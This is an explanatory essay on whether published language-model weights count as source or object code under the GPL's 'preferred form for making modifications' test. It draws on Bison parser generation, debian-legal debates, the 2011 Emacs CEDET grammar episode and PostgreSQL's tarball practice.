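# Releasing Model Weights or Training Recipes: What the GPL's "Preferred Form" Test Implies

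## What is being compared when weights are likened to generated code?

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is a widely used software licence published by the Free Software Foundation. It lets anyone run, change and pass on a program. Anyone who passes the program on in a form other than source code must also offer the source code, which version 3 (GPLv3, 2007) defines as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". This definition is easy to apply to most programs. Programmers edit text files, which a compiler translates into machine instructions, so the text files are the source.

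Language models fit the definition less easily. A language model predicts text, and its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very long list of numbers that developers obtain by training the model on large amounts of writing. Many developers publish the weights but not the training data. People disagree about whether such a developer has released the model's source or only something a machine made from it. Comparing weights with an older kind of machine-made file, the code that a parser generator writes, can help clarify the question.

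### From a grammar to a parser

A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of a piece of text. A calculator needs one to recognise "4 + 9" as a sum, and a compiler needs one before it can translate a line of C. Programmers can write parsers by hand, but many use a parser generator, a program that writes the parser for them from a file of rules, the grammar. Bison is the GNU project's parser generator, and its manual, GNU's *Bison 3.8.1* (2021), teaches it through a series of small calculators. A still smaller one, which can only add whole numbers, needs three rules:

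```
line: exp '\n'      { printf ("%d\n", $1); } ;
exp:  NUM           { $$ = $1; } ;
exp:  exp '+' NUM   { $$ = $1 + $3; } ;
```

Under these rules, an expression followed by a newline makes a line, a number makes an expression, and an expression followed by a plus sign and a number makes a longer expression. Because the third rule refers to itself, the three cover sums of any length. The C fragments in braces run each time the parser recognises the rule beside them. In the third rule, `$1` and `$3` stand for the values of the first and third parts, and `$$` for the value of the whole.

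The programmer saves this as `add.y`, together with a few declarations and some short C functions, one of which splits the typed characters into numbers and signs. The command `bison add.y` then writes a C file, `add.tab.c`, and `cc -o add add.tab.c` compiles it into a program that prints 13 when someone types 4 + 9.

Bison's own work lies in the middle step. It derives from the rules a set of numbered states, each of which stands for a position the parser can have reached, and it settles what the parser does in each state for every symbol that can come next. The adding grammar gives eight states:

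| State | Number | Plus sign | Newline | End of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | go to 1 | error | error | error |
| 1 | apply rule 2 | apply rule 2 | apply rule 2 | apply rule 2 |
| 2 | error | error | error | go to 4 |
| 3 | error | go to 6 | go to 5 | error |
| 4 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 5 | apply rule 1 | apply rule 1 | apply rule 1 | apply rule 1 |
| 6 | go to 7 | error | error | error |
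| 7 | apply rule 3 | apply rule 3 | apply rule 3 | apply rule 3 |

When the parser applies a rule, it replaces the parts it just read with the whole they form and returns to the state it was in before it read them. From state 0, a finished expression leads to state 3 and a finished line to state 2. For "4 + 9", the parser reads 4 and goes to state 1, then turns the 4 into an expression and goes to state 3. It reads the plus sign (state 6) and the 9 (state 7), then applies rule 3, which runs the addition and brings the parser back to state 3 with the value 13. The newline takes it to state 5, where rule 1 prints the result.

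The generated C contains this table as rows of bare numbers, along with a parsing routine that Bison copies in nearly unchanged whatever the grammar. The numbers are hard to read even for a small grammar. The source tree of the operating system FreeBSD includes a parser that Bison 2.3 made from a grammar with 15 rules and 24 states by Bison's count. To save space, Bison packed the moves for all the states into a single array of 24 numbers. When the parser is in state 4 and reads symbol number 5, the routine adds that state's offset, −4, to 5 and gets slot 1. It checks in a second array that slot 1 belongs to symbol 5, then finds in slot 1 of the first array that it should go to state 11. The moves for state 4 occupy slots 0, 1, 2 and 4, while slot 3 belongs to state 0.

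Suppose now that somebody wants the adding program to subtract as well. In the grammar this takes one more line:

```
exp:  exp '-' NUM   { $$ = $1 - $3; } ;
```

Making the change in the tables takes a new symbol, a new move out of state 3, and two new states. State 7 becomes state 8, so every reference to it has to change, and in the packed arrays the new moves have to go wherever there is room. A patient person could do this, but the next run of Bison would overwrite the work, and one wrong number would produce a parser that fails on some inputs with no indication why. Programmers therefore change the grammar and run Bison again. The fragments of C in the braces are a partial exception, since Bison copies them into its output, where a reader can find and edit them. Those edits also last only until Bison runs again.

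"Source code" has two everyday senses, and `add.tab.c` is source code in only one of them. The first sense is text in a programming language, which includes `add.tab.c`; GNU describes Bison's main output as a C source file. The second sense depends on how the file was made. GNU's advice to maintainers, *Making Releases*, divides a program's files into source files, which people write, and non-source files, which programs produce from them, and it counts Bison's output as non-source. Object code ordinarily means the machine instructions a compiler produces, such as the finished `add`, but GPLv3 uses the term for any form of a work that is not its source. A release tarball is the compressed archive in which a project publishes one version of its files. GNU's maintainers commonly include the generated parser in it alongside the grammar so that users don't have to install Bison.

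### From data to weights

The second pipeline begins with examples instead of the rules used in the first. For instance, a developer might want a model with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, to add two numbers. Given *a* and *b*, the model outputs *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*. The developer collects examples of addition (4 and 9 make 13, 3 and 7 make 10) instead of writing a rule for it, sets both weights to a starting value such as 0.5, and lets the training code correct them.

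For the inputs 4 and 9, the model first outputs 6.5, which is 6.5 below the correct sum of 13. The training code raises each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplied. With a step size of 0.01, *w*₁ rises by 0.01 × 6.5 × 4 = 0.26, to 0.76, and *w*₂ rises by 0.01 × 6.5 × 9 = 0.585, to 1.085. The same inputs now give 12.805. More examples push both weights towards 1. When both reach 1, the model adds correctly, and someone who looked at the two weights could see why.

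Language models often have billions of weights, and working out a rule from them is a research problem. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the models' usual structure. A tokenizer cuts text into short units called tokens. The weights are arranged in a stack of blocks, each made of layers of matrices. People design the architecture, which fixes how information passes from one layer to the next, and training sets the values of the weights.

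Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the web, and filtering it, for instance by removing duplicates and junk. Pretraining comes next, the long first stage of training on this general material. Stoltz and colleagues give Common Crawl and The Pile, two large text collections, as typical corpora, and predicting the next word as a typical task. At each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training code computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really did follow:

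loss = −ln *p*

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30; at 0.2, it is 1.61. The code then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole corpus. The resulting base weights are good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training covers everything the developer does to the weights after the initial training. It starts from the base weights and continues training on smaller and more specific material, such as questions with good answers, or answers that people have ranked by preference. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training. A finished model can be the product of several training runs, each with its own data and settings, and each starting from the weights the previous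 run produced.

After training, the developer may publish the weights on its own website or a repository such as Hugging Face, which receives one to two thousand models a day by Stoltz and colleagues' count. Anyone can then run the model if they have suitable hardware, the tokenizer and a program that carries out the architecture's arithmetic.

A training recipe consists of the training data, the code that processed the data and trained the model on it, and the settings and order of the training stages. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download, whether or not the developer has published the recipe. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training procedure. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) arranged releases along a spectrum of openness and matched each step to a counterpart in software. Its example of a fully open model was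 GPT-NeoX, from the research group EleutherAI, which it matched to open source software. It matched "source-available" software to BLOOM, whose weights, data and code anyone can download but whose licence restricts their use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that many releases advertised as open leave out the training data or the full code, and argues that "open source" therefore often overstates how transparent they are.

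### The proposed correspondence

Laid side by side, the two pipelines suggest a matching of parts:

| | Parser | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Grammar | Training data |
| What does the converting | Parser generator (Bison) | Training code, with its settings |
| What comes out | Generated C, with its number tables | Weights |
| What reads the numbers | Parsing routine copied from Bison | Program that implements the architecture |

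The last two rows overlap for the parser because Bison puts the parsing tables and the routine that reads them into one file. Strictly, the weights resemble only the parsing tables.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Tesla, likened training to compiling in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In his account, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, and training compiles them into a binary, the finished network. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) takes a similar view of releases, saying that "source" used to mean the complete blueprint, whereas open weights supply "only the finished artifact". *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) states that weights are not source code because they are parameters learned from data and computation. That is true in the sense that nobody typed them, but it does not show that people prefer to modify some other form, and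 the same paper reports no consensus on how open source principles apply to weights.

The correspondence is best treated as a hypothesis. If it holds, a developer who publishes only weights has done something like shipping `add.tab.c` and withholding `add.y`. It might fail because a grammar is a short set of instructions that somebody wrote for Bison to read, whereas most training data is text that people wrote for other reasons. Bison also makes its tables in one pass, with nothing that resembles post-training. Whether differences like these matter depends on four things.

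One difference is how people modify each artefact. Bison cannot adjust last year's tables to fit a new grammar, but training code can adjust existing weights. In the two-weight example, a developer who wanted subtraction could continue training the finished weights on new examples until *w*₂ had moved from 1 to −1, without needing the old examples. Anybody who downloads a model can train it further in the same way, which practitioners call fine-tuning. How many of the changes people want can be made by fine-tuning is an empirical question that the toy example cannot answer.

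The comparison also depends on how easily the output can be regenerated from its source. The same version of Bison, given the same grammar and options, writes the same parser almost instantly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that machine learning breaks this link between source and output, and that a third party cannot reconstruct a model from the weights alone, the training code alone or the dataset alone. Cost also matters, since a recipe that only a handful of companies could afford to run is less useful to most recipients than a grammar they can process on any laptop.

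Third, the two cases differ in what outsiders can check. Someone who reads the three rules in `add.y` can see that the program adds, and can run Bison to confirm that the C file came from them. Someone who has only a model's weights can observe its outputs and examine the activity inside the network, but cannot tell from the weights alone whether the developer trained the model as described. *If open source is to win, it must go public* goes too far in saying that researchers who lack the data and the post-training methods can only observe an open-weights model's outputs.

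Finally, the inputs differ in legal status. The author of a grammar usually owns it and can release it under the GPL without asking anyone. Training data mostly belongs to other people, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* lists unclear copyright status and differences between jurisdictions among the reasons sharing it is risky. A developer may therefore have the right to publish the weights but no clear right to publish the text used to train them.

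## What does the GPL's "preferred form" test require?

Two versions of the GPL are in wide use. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License* (1991), or GPLv2, defines source code in section 3. The Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), or GPLv3, repeats the definition word for word in section 1. GPLv3 uses the term Corresponding Source for what must accompany a copy in any form other than source. It treats a work already in source form as its own Corresponding Source, so someone who distributes such a work need not supply anything further.

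If model weights are source code, distributing them is therefore enough under the GPL, but if they are object code, the distributor must also provide everything needed to produce them.

### What must come with a compiled parser

Suppose Alice writes the small adding grammar, `add.y`, and releases it under GPLv3. Bob compiles it and wants to hand out the finished program, `add`.

Bob has to supply the Corresponding Source, which includes the source code a recipient needs to build, install, run and modify the program. Here that means `add.y`. Scripts that control those steps count too, so if Alice put the `bison` and `cc` commands in a makefile (a file of build commands), Bob must also supply the makefile.

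Bob does not have to supply System Libraries, which are roughly the standard components that come with an operating system or a compiler, such as the library that contains `printf`. He also does not have to supply "general-purpose tools or generally available free programs", such as Bison and the C compiler, if he used them unmodified and they are not part of the work. But if Alice had altered Bison to accept her own notation, the public version could not process her grammar, and Bob would have to supply the source of her altered version. He would also have to supply the source of a generator that Alice had written for this one program and never published, because it would be neither general-purpose nor generally available.

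The last exemption covers anything users can "regenerate automatically" from other parts of the Corresponding Source. Bob can leave out `add.tab.c` because anyone with Bison can regenerate it from the grammar with one command. He can't send `add.tab.c` in place of the grammar, because no tool turns it back into the file Alice wrote. If Alice had edited `add.tab.c` by hand, for example to fix a bug, Bob would have to supply her edited file, because running Bison again would not reproduce her changes.

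GPLv2 is less detailed, though for a parser it comes to nearly the same thing:

| | GPLv2 | GPLv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Build scripts | Due, if they control compilation and installation | Due, if they control building, installing, running or modifying |
| Tools such as Bison | No general rule; an exception for what normally comes with the operating system's major components | Exempt if unmodified and not part of the work |
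| Files that users can regenerate | No rule | Exempt |
| Meaning of "object code" | Undefined | Any form that is not source |

Bison copies a parsing routine into `add` but is not otherwise one of the modules that make up the program, so Bob would not have to supply Bison under GPLv2 either.

The *Software Freedom Law Center Guide to GPL Compliance* (Moglen and Choudhary, 2014) interprets GPLv2 as requiring enough material to build both a version "precisely equivalent to the executable delivered" and modified versions. This is a strict standard, set out by lawyers whose organisation advised the Free Software Foundation on GPLv3. Bison users meet it without extra effort, but it would be much harder to meet with a process whose output varied from run to run.

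### Whether the generated C may go out at all

In August 2002, contributors to Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, disputed whether people may distribute generated C code even when they include the grammar it was generated from. The dispute began with VCG, a program for drawing graphs. That spring, DuPont (2002), in *Re: Is this circumvention of the GPL?*, had pointed out that Debian carried a version of VCG with deliberately "uglified" C code under the GPL. On debian-legal, the mailing list where contributors discuss licences, Walter Landry argued that Debian could not distribute these files because they were not the preferred form for modification. Richard Braakman (2002), in *Re: Bug#158529*, meant to disagree but changed his mind after rereading the licence. He also noticed that the same reasoning applied to the C code that parser generators produce.

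Braakman's argument started from copyright law, under which nobody may copy a program without permission. Sections 1 and 2 of GPLv2 permit copying source code, and Section 3 permits copying "object code or executable form" if the source comes too. Yacc, an older parser generator whose grammars Bison accepts, generates C that is not the preferred form, so that C is not source. It is not object code either, if that term has the technical meaning compiler writers give it. No section then permits anyone to distribute the C, with or without the grammar. Braakman thought this was a bug in the licence and hoped the next version would fix it.

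Thomas Bushnell, whose reply Braakman quotes, argued that distributors must ship the Yacc grammar, since the C alone is not adequate, but can then ship the C as well. Langasek defended this view in *Re: Bug#158529*, arguing that the C is a derived work, which the GPL lets people redistribute, and that the preferred-form clause settles only what they must distribute, not what else they may. Braakman replied in *source obfuscators and the GPL* that the problem was a lack of permission to distribute the C, not a limit on doing so. If section 2 did cover every derived work, he argued, it would also let people distribute the output of obfuscators, and even ordinary compiled programs, without supplying source.

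Another message, *Re: source obfuscators and the GPL* (2002), offered a solution, asserting that Yacc's C output "*IS* object code". If so, Section 3 would apply, and people could distribute the C whenever the grammar came with it.

Braakman was right that the wording had a gap, though Bushnell's conclusion was the sensible one. GPLv3 closed the gap in 2007 with a broader definition of object code, which covers `add.tab.c` even though a programmer can open that file in an editor. A file of weights could likewise be object code without containing any machine instructions.

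### Preferred by whom, for which changes, and when

The Free Software Foundation allows people to use the GPL for works other than software. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* sets only one condition, that people can tell which form of the work is its source. This is usually clear for a parser. The GPL's "preferred form" definition is harder to apply when people disagree about which form they would rather edit, because it doesn't specify whose preference counts.

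One contributor complained that the variable names in VCG's uglified code were strings of the letter O and the digit 0, so alike that disassembled machine code might be easier to read. Phillips (2002), in *Re: Bad license on VCG?*, nevertheless insisted that the files were source, arguing that the preferred form is the best of the forms "which are available to you" and that nobody outside had anything better. Jeff Licquia, replying in *Re: Bad license on VCG?* (2002), asked where the GPL mentioned availability. He argued that everyone in the debate would rather edit the readable original if they could, so the original was the source whether they had it or not.

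The text supports Licquia's reading. On Phillips's reading, an author could turn object code into source by withholding the original. Moglen and Choudhary likewise hold that code too heavily obfuscated for practical modification does not count as complete source. Phillips's reading is more attractive when the original no longer exists. If Alice lost every copy of `add.y`, Bob could never distribute the program under Licquia's standard, because nobody could give him that file.

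A year later, people on the list argued about the preferences of those who modify a work, rather than its author's. One participant proposed that anyone who could reasonably show that they preferred a certain form had met the GPL's terms. Suffield (2003), in *Re: a minimal copyleft*, objected that a company could then edit a GPL program's binary, declare that its business model made it prefer binaries, and withhold the source of its changes. Langasek accepted that consequence because he thought somebody who really made substantial changes to a binary by hand should be free to distribute the result, and "my masochism should not make me ineligible". Suffield answered that a company could write its changes in C, compile them, and patch the compiled functions into the binary. He doubted that any court would let a licensee set the terms of a licence this way.

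Langasek and Suffield can both be right about their own examples. Langasek's programmer edited the binary itself, so no better form of those changes exists. Suffield's company wrote its changes in C and would go back to the C to revise them, whatever it claimed to prefer. How people make their changes distinguishes the two cases better than what they say they prefer.

The definition also doesn't specify which kinds of "making modifications" count. A programmer who wants to add subtraction to the calculator needs the grammar, but might well start from the generated C to speed up the parsing routine on one kind of processor. This causes little trouble with parsers because most of the changes people want are to the language. But the definition assumes that a work has one preferred form, so if people preferred one form for half of their changes and a different form for the other half, it would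 provide no way to choose between them.

The preferred form can also change over time. A programmer might generate a parser from a grammar once, then edit the C by hand for several years and never open the grammar again. By then anyone changing the parser would edit the C, and the grammar would no longer match it. Renaming one variable in the generated file would not change the preferred form. The GPL sets no threshold between these extremes, but it treats a modified version as a new work based on the old one, so the source form of version 5 can differ from that of version 1.

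### What the Bison exception covers

Bison's licence includes a special exception for generated parsers, which concerns the Free Software Foundation's own copyright in the parsing routine. The exception does not give permission to ship a parser without its grammar.

The file `add.tab.c` combines Alice's work (the tables and her C fragments) with the foundation's (the parsing routine). According to the foundation's FAQ, text copied from Bison, such as the parsing routine, keeps the licence it had there, while the part derived from the input has the same copyright status as the input.

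A 1988 message, *How the GNU copyright applies to output of language translators*, already made this division. It explained that the parser Bison copied into its output carried GNU's copyright but "the tables and such" did not, so a developer could write a replacement routine and distribute the rest freely. Anybody who kept GNU's routine had to make the whole program free software. The Free Software Foundation's Bison manual says this condition was unplanned and resulted from putting all of Bison's code under the ordinary GPL. The foundation never imposed such a condition on programs compiled with its C compiler. It eventually decided that the condition did little to persuade people to free their software. Bison 1.24 added an exception for LALR(1) parsers in C, and version 2.2 extended it to the other parsers Bison can generate. A later form of the notice, which Broadcom reproduces in its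 product documentation, lets people distribute a larger work containing the routine on any terms, unless that work is itself a parser generator built on the routine.

The exception lets Alice sell `add` as a closed program. Bob, who received her grammar under the GPL, must still provide `add.y` to his recipients, because the foundation can waive only its own claim on the file, not Alice's.

A similar point applies to Flex, which generates code for splitting text into symbols and is often used with Bison. In 1999 a developer asked Vern Paxson, who was responsible for Flex, whether a company that gave its customer only object code also had to hand over the generated C or the grammar files. In *Re: Regarding distribution of flex and yacc based grammars*, Paxson (1999) answered no to both for Flex, and said he did not know the current position for Bison. His answer concerned what Flex's licence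 requires of its users. If the company had taken its grammar from somebody else's GPL program, it would have had to check that program's licence as well.

A federal court in Illinois considered the Bison exception in 2004. Computer Associates had bought the maker of EDBA, a database program. Quest Software hired five people who had worked on EDBA, and there was evidence that three of them brought its code with them. Computer Associates sued Quest for copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets. A line in EDBA's code showed that its parser came from Bison 1.25, and Quest argued that Computer Associates was breaking the GPL by claiming copyright in a program containing Bison code.

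The judge disagreed. Moran (2004), in *Computer Associates International v. Quest Software, Inc.*, quoted the exception, found no sign that anyone had used a Bison older than 1.24, and called the parser code "the creation of plaintiff". He granted a preliminary injunction against Quest. Whether a grammar must accompany its parser never came up, and could hardly have, because EDBA was proprietary and its owner kept all of its source secret. But the case offers a little evidence about what programmers prefer. Quest's developers had access to everything and made heavy use of the grammar. By one expert's estimate, Quest's original code included about 2,897 of the 7,369 lines in EDBA's grammar source.

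*Judge Grants Computer Associates Injunction In Case That Tests Open Source Licensing* (Meland, 2004) described the case as one of the first to interpret the GPL. Phil Albert, a patent attorney and LinuxInsider columnist, replied to reports of this kind that the court "did not interpret the GPL at all". He added that Quest had no standing to raise the matter, because if Computer Associates had broken the terms on GPL code, the owner of that code would have to sue. Albert is closer to the truth. Judge Moran made some general remarks about the GPL, including a mistaken one about programs being in the public domain, but his ruling on the parser rests on the exception and does not address the definition of source code.

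### Whom the test binds

Alice could have published `add.tab.c` under the GPL and kept `add.y` to herself without violating the licence. The GPL is a permission that a copyright holder gives to other people, and she does not need permission to distribute her own work. The foundation's FAQ says that the developer "is not bound by it", but also that a developer who does what the licence forbids to others will lose moral standing in the community. Bob does have to meet the licence's conditions, because under section 9 of GPLv3 nothing else allows him to copy or change Alice's program.

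This can leave recipients unable to comply with the license. If Alice publishes only the generated C, Bob has no grammar to pass on. Licquia thought Debian had this problem with VCG. He wrote that the author did not have to reveal anything, but that Debian needed to distribute compiled programs and could not meet the conditions for doing so without the real source. Phillips, quoted in Licquia's reply, thought it obvious that the author wanted people to distribute the files. Licquia thought that a written exception from the author would solve the problem, and that it would take a lawyer to say whether one was implied. Redistributors of GNU Emacs, the foundation's own text editor, once had the same problem because it shipped with generated parsers but not their grammars.

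A developer who releases model weights under the GPL without the recipe would also not be violating the license, provided that it owned everything in the release. But if the weights were object code, nobody else could lawfully pass them on. Someone who fine-tuned the model and published the result would be in Bob's position.

Private use carries no duty to provide source. GPLv3 lets people run and modify a program for themselves without conditions, and it does not count interaction over a network as distribution if no copy is transferred. A company could therefore run somebody else's GPL model on its own servers and sell access to it without owing its customers the source. Recipients who are entitled to source may also find it hard to enforce that right. Moglen and Choudhary wrote in 2014 that only copyright holders or their agents can sue for infringement, which would leave Bob's users relying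 on Alice to sue.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do not require anyone to supply source. Apache 2.0 defines "Source" as the preferred form for making modifications, but lets people distribute the work in either source or object form. Many open-weight models carry one of these licences, and anyone may pass on those weights without the recipe, whether the weights count as source or object form.

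## How have projects that ship a grammar and its generated parser handled the test?

Most projects that use a parser generator publish the grammar and the generated code together, so they never have to think about the preferred form. GNU Emacs published generated code without the grammar, and in the summer of 2011 its developers argued on a public mailing list about what the GPL required of them. Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL and was then president of the Free Software Foundation, took part. No court looked at the case, so his answers are only evidence of how the licence's author reads it.

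### Parsers without grammars

In September 2009 Chong Yidong, an Emacs maintainer, was adding CEDET to Emacs. CEDET is a collection of programming tools that volunteers developed in their own repository. Some of the tools use the structure of the program a user is editing, so CEDET has parsers for several programming languages. Two generators, Bovine and Wisent, produce these parsers from grammars and output them in Emacs Lisp, the language people use to extend Emacs.

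CEDET was large, and Chong wanted to trim it. In *CEDET merge question*, Chong (2009) asked whether Emacs could drop the generators. David Engster, a CEDET developer, said it depended on whether people should be able to edit and compile grammars with Emacs alone. Chong decided to take only the generated Lisp and leave the grammars in CEDET's repository. Stallman asked in the same discussion whether Bison could do Wisent's job.

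Emacs 23.2 and 23.3 included the generated parsers but not their grammars. In *Re: State of the CEDET merge* (July 2011), the contributor David Kastrup asked whether the next version would also contain "unmaintainable binary content without source code, the preferred form of modification". He added that the generators and their documentation were missing too. A few days later he called the parsers "binary blobs" that users could neither fix nor extend.

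The parsers were Lisp text files, not binaries. Chong apologised and explained that he had thought the GPL was satisfied "since the parsers are Emacs Lisp source code". His mistake was to take "source code" in its everyday sense of text in a programming language, whereas the licence defines it as the form people prefer to edit.

Stallman (2011), in *Compiled files without sources????*, called the omission a very grave problem, ethically as well as legally. The next day he wrote that anyone redistributing the two releases was violating the GPL "through no fault of his own", and that Emacs had to delete the parsers or add what they were made from. Chong offered to put the grammars in a separate archive alongside the Emacs tarball. Stallman refused because he wanted people who passed on the tarball in the most natural way to comply with the licence without any extra step.

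### The hand edits

Adding the grammars exposed another problem. Chong had edited the generated Lisp by hand, so running the generators on the grammars produced files that differed from the ones in Emacs. Stallman said this was "like distributing a patched binary" and asked for a script that would make the same edits.

Chong objected that forbidding developers to edit a generator's output by hand would be a usage restriction. Another participant, Thien-Thi Nguyen, replied that the differences were harmless but that nobody could account for them. He argued that the project should record any manual edits and distribute any program that edits the output. Stallman likewise said that the issue was what Emacs had to provide. He wrote, "Somewhat related source code is not enough", but said that the grammar and a script together would make up the source.

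Chong then made a better argument, that developers had modified the generated code "as though it was source code, not as though it was object code". Editing a file by hand does add content that no generator can reproduce. But Emacs already included the edited files. Its users had no way to change a grammar rule and get a parser that worked in Emacs, because rerunning the generator would have discarded Chong's edits without showing what they were.

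The edits Chong listed were routine: new file names, corrected copyright headers, changes to the names by which Emacs loads the files, and some reordering of code to avoid compiler warnings. As an example, he compared his edited makefile parser with a freshly generated one. The parsing tables differed only by one space at the end of a line. At the top of the file, Chong had replaced the generator's all-capitals notice against manual editing with a line naming the grammar.

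He also complained that a script would be just a diff, a list of the lines that differ between two files, which anybody could make. This was true of anybody who had the grammar, the generator and the edited file. Stallman accepted a diff with a command to apply it, but said a better script would find each piece of code and move it, so that it still worked after someone changed the source. A diff can fail to apply when a new grammar rule changes the lines around an edit. Stallman added that Emacs had to comply completely, not just 99%.

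### Corrected releases and a permission

On 2 August Chong uploaded versions 23.2a and 23.3a, which contained grammars, a diff of the hand edits and instructions for applying it. Chong (2011) described the grammars as "part of the real source code" in the announcement, *Corrected tarballs for Emacs 23.2 and 23.3*. A package history kept by CentOS (2011) records a switch to 23.3a on 8 August, six days after the upload, made because people need the grammars to modify the parsers.

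New tarballs did not help people who had already distributed the old ones. In *Letting the users off the hook*, Stallman (2011) therefore gave everyone the foundation's permission to distribute 23.2 and 23.3 without the grammars, including versions with unrelated modifications. An earlier message from Stallman had named the wrong releases. *Emacs and the GPL* (Edge, 2011) explains why he did not also have to forgive past violations. The permission ended the violation, and under GPLv3 a distributor who stops violating the licence regains its rights unless the copyright holder complains within 60 days. GPLv2 does not reinstate rights automatically.

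Kastrup pointed out, against the press coverage, that the foundation had not violated the GPL, because it owned the copyright in Emacs. The legal risk fell on everyone else, and Stephen Turnbull, a developer of the rival editor XEmacs, thought there were probably millions of infringing copies. But contributors to Emacs assign their copyright to the foundation under contracts, and Kastrup said these did not let it distribute generated code without source. Stallman answered that the foundation had released the grammars in a different package. Kastrup asked which package he meant, since CEDET was not a GNU project and was hosted on another organisation's servers. Stallman's defence looks weak here, because the foundation was relying on outsiders to keep the missing files available.

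People also disagreed about how serious the episode was. In *GNU Emacs Developers Will Fix It; Please Calm Down*, Bradley Kühn (2011), who enforced the GPL, called it an honest mistake by volunteers. He contrasted Emacs with hundreds of companies on his list that ignored requests for source. Stallman endorsed a correspondent's harsher description of it as a deliberate omission for the developers' convenience. The emails support parts of both views. Chong left the grammars out on purpose in 2009, but he does not seem to have known that the licence required them.

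The first correction was also incomplete. Engster noticed that two grammars were still missing, one of which described the notation the grammars are written in. Chong issued 23.2b and 23.3b in November. The project withdrew early test versions of Emacs 24 because they lacked the same two files.

Ulrich Mueller, who packaged Emacs for the Gentoo system, declined to move to 23.3b. Every file in it had a new timestamp, so the build regenerated some unrelated files, and a bug wrote their contents twice. Eleven Gentoo teams would have had to test Emacs again for two files that did not affect how it ran. Chong thought the problem too small to justify new tarballs, but Stallman disagreed.

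### Why the generators mattered

Many accounts say that the files missing from Emacs distributions were Bison grammars. *Emacs distributions are not GPL-compliant* (corbet, 2011) refers to "parsers created with Bison", and Kühn and Edge also wrote of Bison grammars. Engster corrected this, explaining that the grammars were not compatible with Bison and were "practically useless" without Bovine and Wisent. The confusion is understandable, since Engster himself had described them in 2009 as Bison grammars extended with Lisp expressions.

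The correction matters for the GPL test because it affects how easily a recipient can use the grammars. Bison is easy to install, so a recipient of a Bison grammar can start work at once, but someone who received only CEDET's grammars would have to fetch CEDET first. GPLv3 probably did not oblige redistributors to supply the two generators, as CEDET was a generally available free program. But a release can meet the licence's terms and still be hard to use.

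Engster had at first thought that leaving out the grammars did little harm, since anyone who downloaded CEDET for its generators would get the grammars too. Kastrup replied that those would not be the versions that matched the parsers in Emacs. Engster agreed and said that Emacs should have included the grammars. A change in the development version of Emacs had also broken one of the generators, Bovine, so Chong had to run it in Emacs 23 to make his comparison.

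GNU's written rules changed during the dispute. Its standards for maintainers had allowed a release to include non-source files if they were up to date and did not depend on the type of machine. GNU (2011) reworded that passage on 1 August, and the current text says that such files may go out "along with the source files they are generated from". This was a clarification, because the old text already required a release to contain all the source files, but the new wording would have answered Chong's question in 2009.

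### When the generated file becomes the source

Readers of Edge's article raised a more general objection. jmorris42 (2011), in *Preferred form*, argued that because Chong had made his changes in the Lisp files, there was a fairly strong case that those files were the preferred form, even though a program had first generated them. He gave the example of a short script that turns a list of area codes into a C header file. Afterwards, a programmer would be as likely to correct an area code in the header as to edit the list and rerun the script. He asked whether a GPL program would then have to include the list and the script.

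Another commenter, giraffedata, accepted that generated code can become source but doubted that this had happened in Emacs. As he understood it, the developers changed the grammar, compiled it and then edited the result. He expected that in a real dispute, how the accused distributor had modified the code would count heavily.

A third commenter gave the best example, the project template. Django, a framework for building websites, has a command that writes a starter set of files for a new site. The programmer then fills in those files and edits them for as long as the site exists. Nobody would change a finished site by altering the template and running the command again, because that would produce another empty site. The generated files, rather than the template, are therefore the source from the first edit onwards.

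In the 2009 discussion, a participant said that people working on Emacs would still need easy access to the generators. Chong answered that changes should go into CEDET's repository first and that Emacs would then merge them, except for changes needed to fit CEDET into Emacs. The developers were therefore changing the grammars whenever they wanted to change what a parser recognised, and they edited the Lisp only to fit it into Emacs. jmorris42 is right that a generated file can become source, but Emacs is a poor example of this.

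### Why projects ship both forms

PostgreSQL, a database system, shipped generated parsers for many years, and its developers have explained why they started and why they stopped. Its grammar for the query language SQL is a Bison file, `gram.y`. The release tarball contained this grammar, the C code that Bison generated from it, and the output of other tools. PostgreSQL's licence is permissive and doesn't require anyone to supply source, so the project did this out of custom and convenience rather than to comply with the GPL.

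Eisentraut (2023) says in the *pgsql* message accompanying the change that tools such as Bison were sometimes hard to get, or to get in the right version. Including their output let people build PostgreSQL without them. The GNU project gives much the same reason for including such output in its own releases.

By about 2020 this reason had weakened. In *get rid of distprep?*, Eisentraut proposed dropping the build step that added the prebuilt files, which had grown in number from three or four to more than 100, not counting documentation. He doubted that anyone still had trouble installing Bison, and thought most people who worked on the source used the project's repository, which did not contain the prebuilt files. Tom Lane, another PostgreSQL developer, agreed about Bison but not about the documentation, because every operating system packaged the documentation tools differently and one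 of the tools might try to download missing parts from the internet during a build. Shipping the built documentation therefore still saved other people a good deal of work.

The project removed the prebuilt files, including the documentation, on 6 November 2023. One of Eisentraut's two reasons was that the build system had to work both with and without the generated files already present. This was complicated with the old build tool and looked close to impossible with a newer one, Meson, which puts everything it builds in a separate directory. If somebody unpacked the tarball, changed `gram.y` and built with Meson, Bison would write a new `gram.h`, a file of definitions that the rest of the program needs, in the build directory. The compiler would still use the old `gram.h` from the tarball, so the copy PostgreSQL had included for convenience would have kept people from changing the grammar.

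The other reason was that people increasingly wanted to trace where software came from. They could follow a change into the repository, and follow a tarball to the packages that users install, but Eisentraut called the step from repository to tarball "obscure and in some cases non-reproducible". A backdoor discovered a few months later in the compression tool xz was a concrete example of the problem, because it relied on a file present only in the release tarballs. PostgreSQL's tarball now contains the repository's files plus one file of installation instructions, so anyone who builds from it needs Bison.

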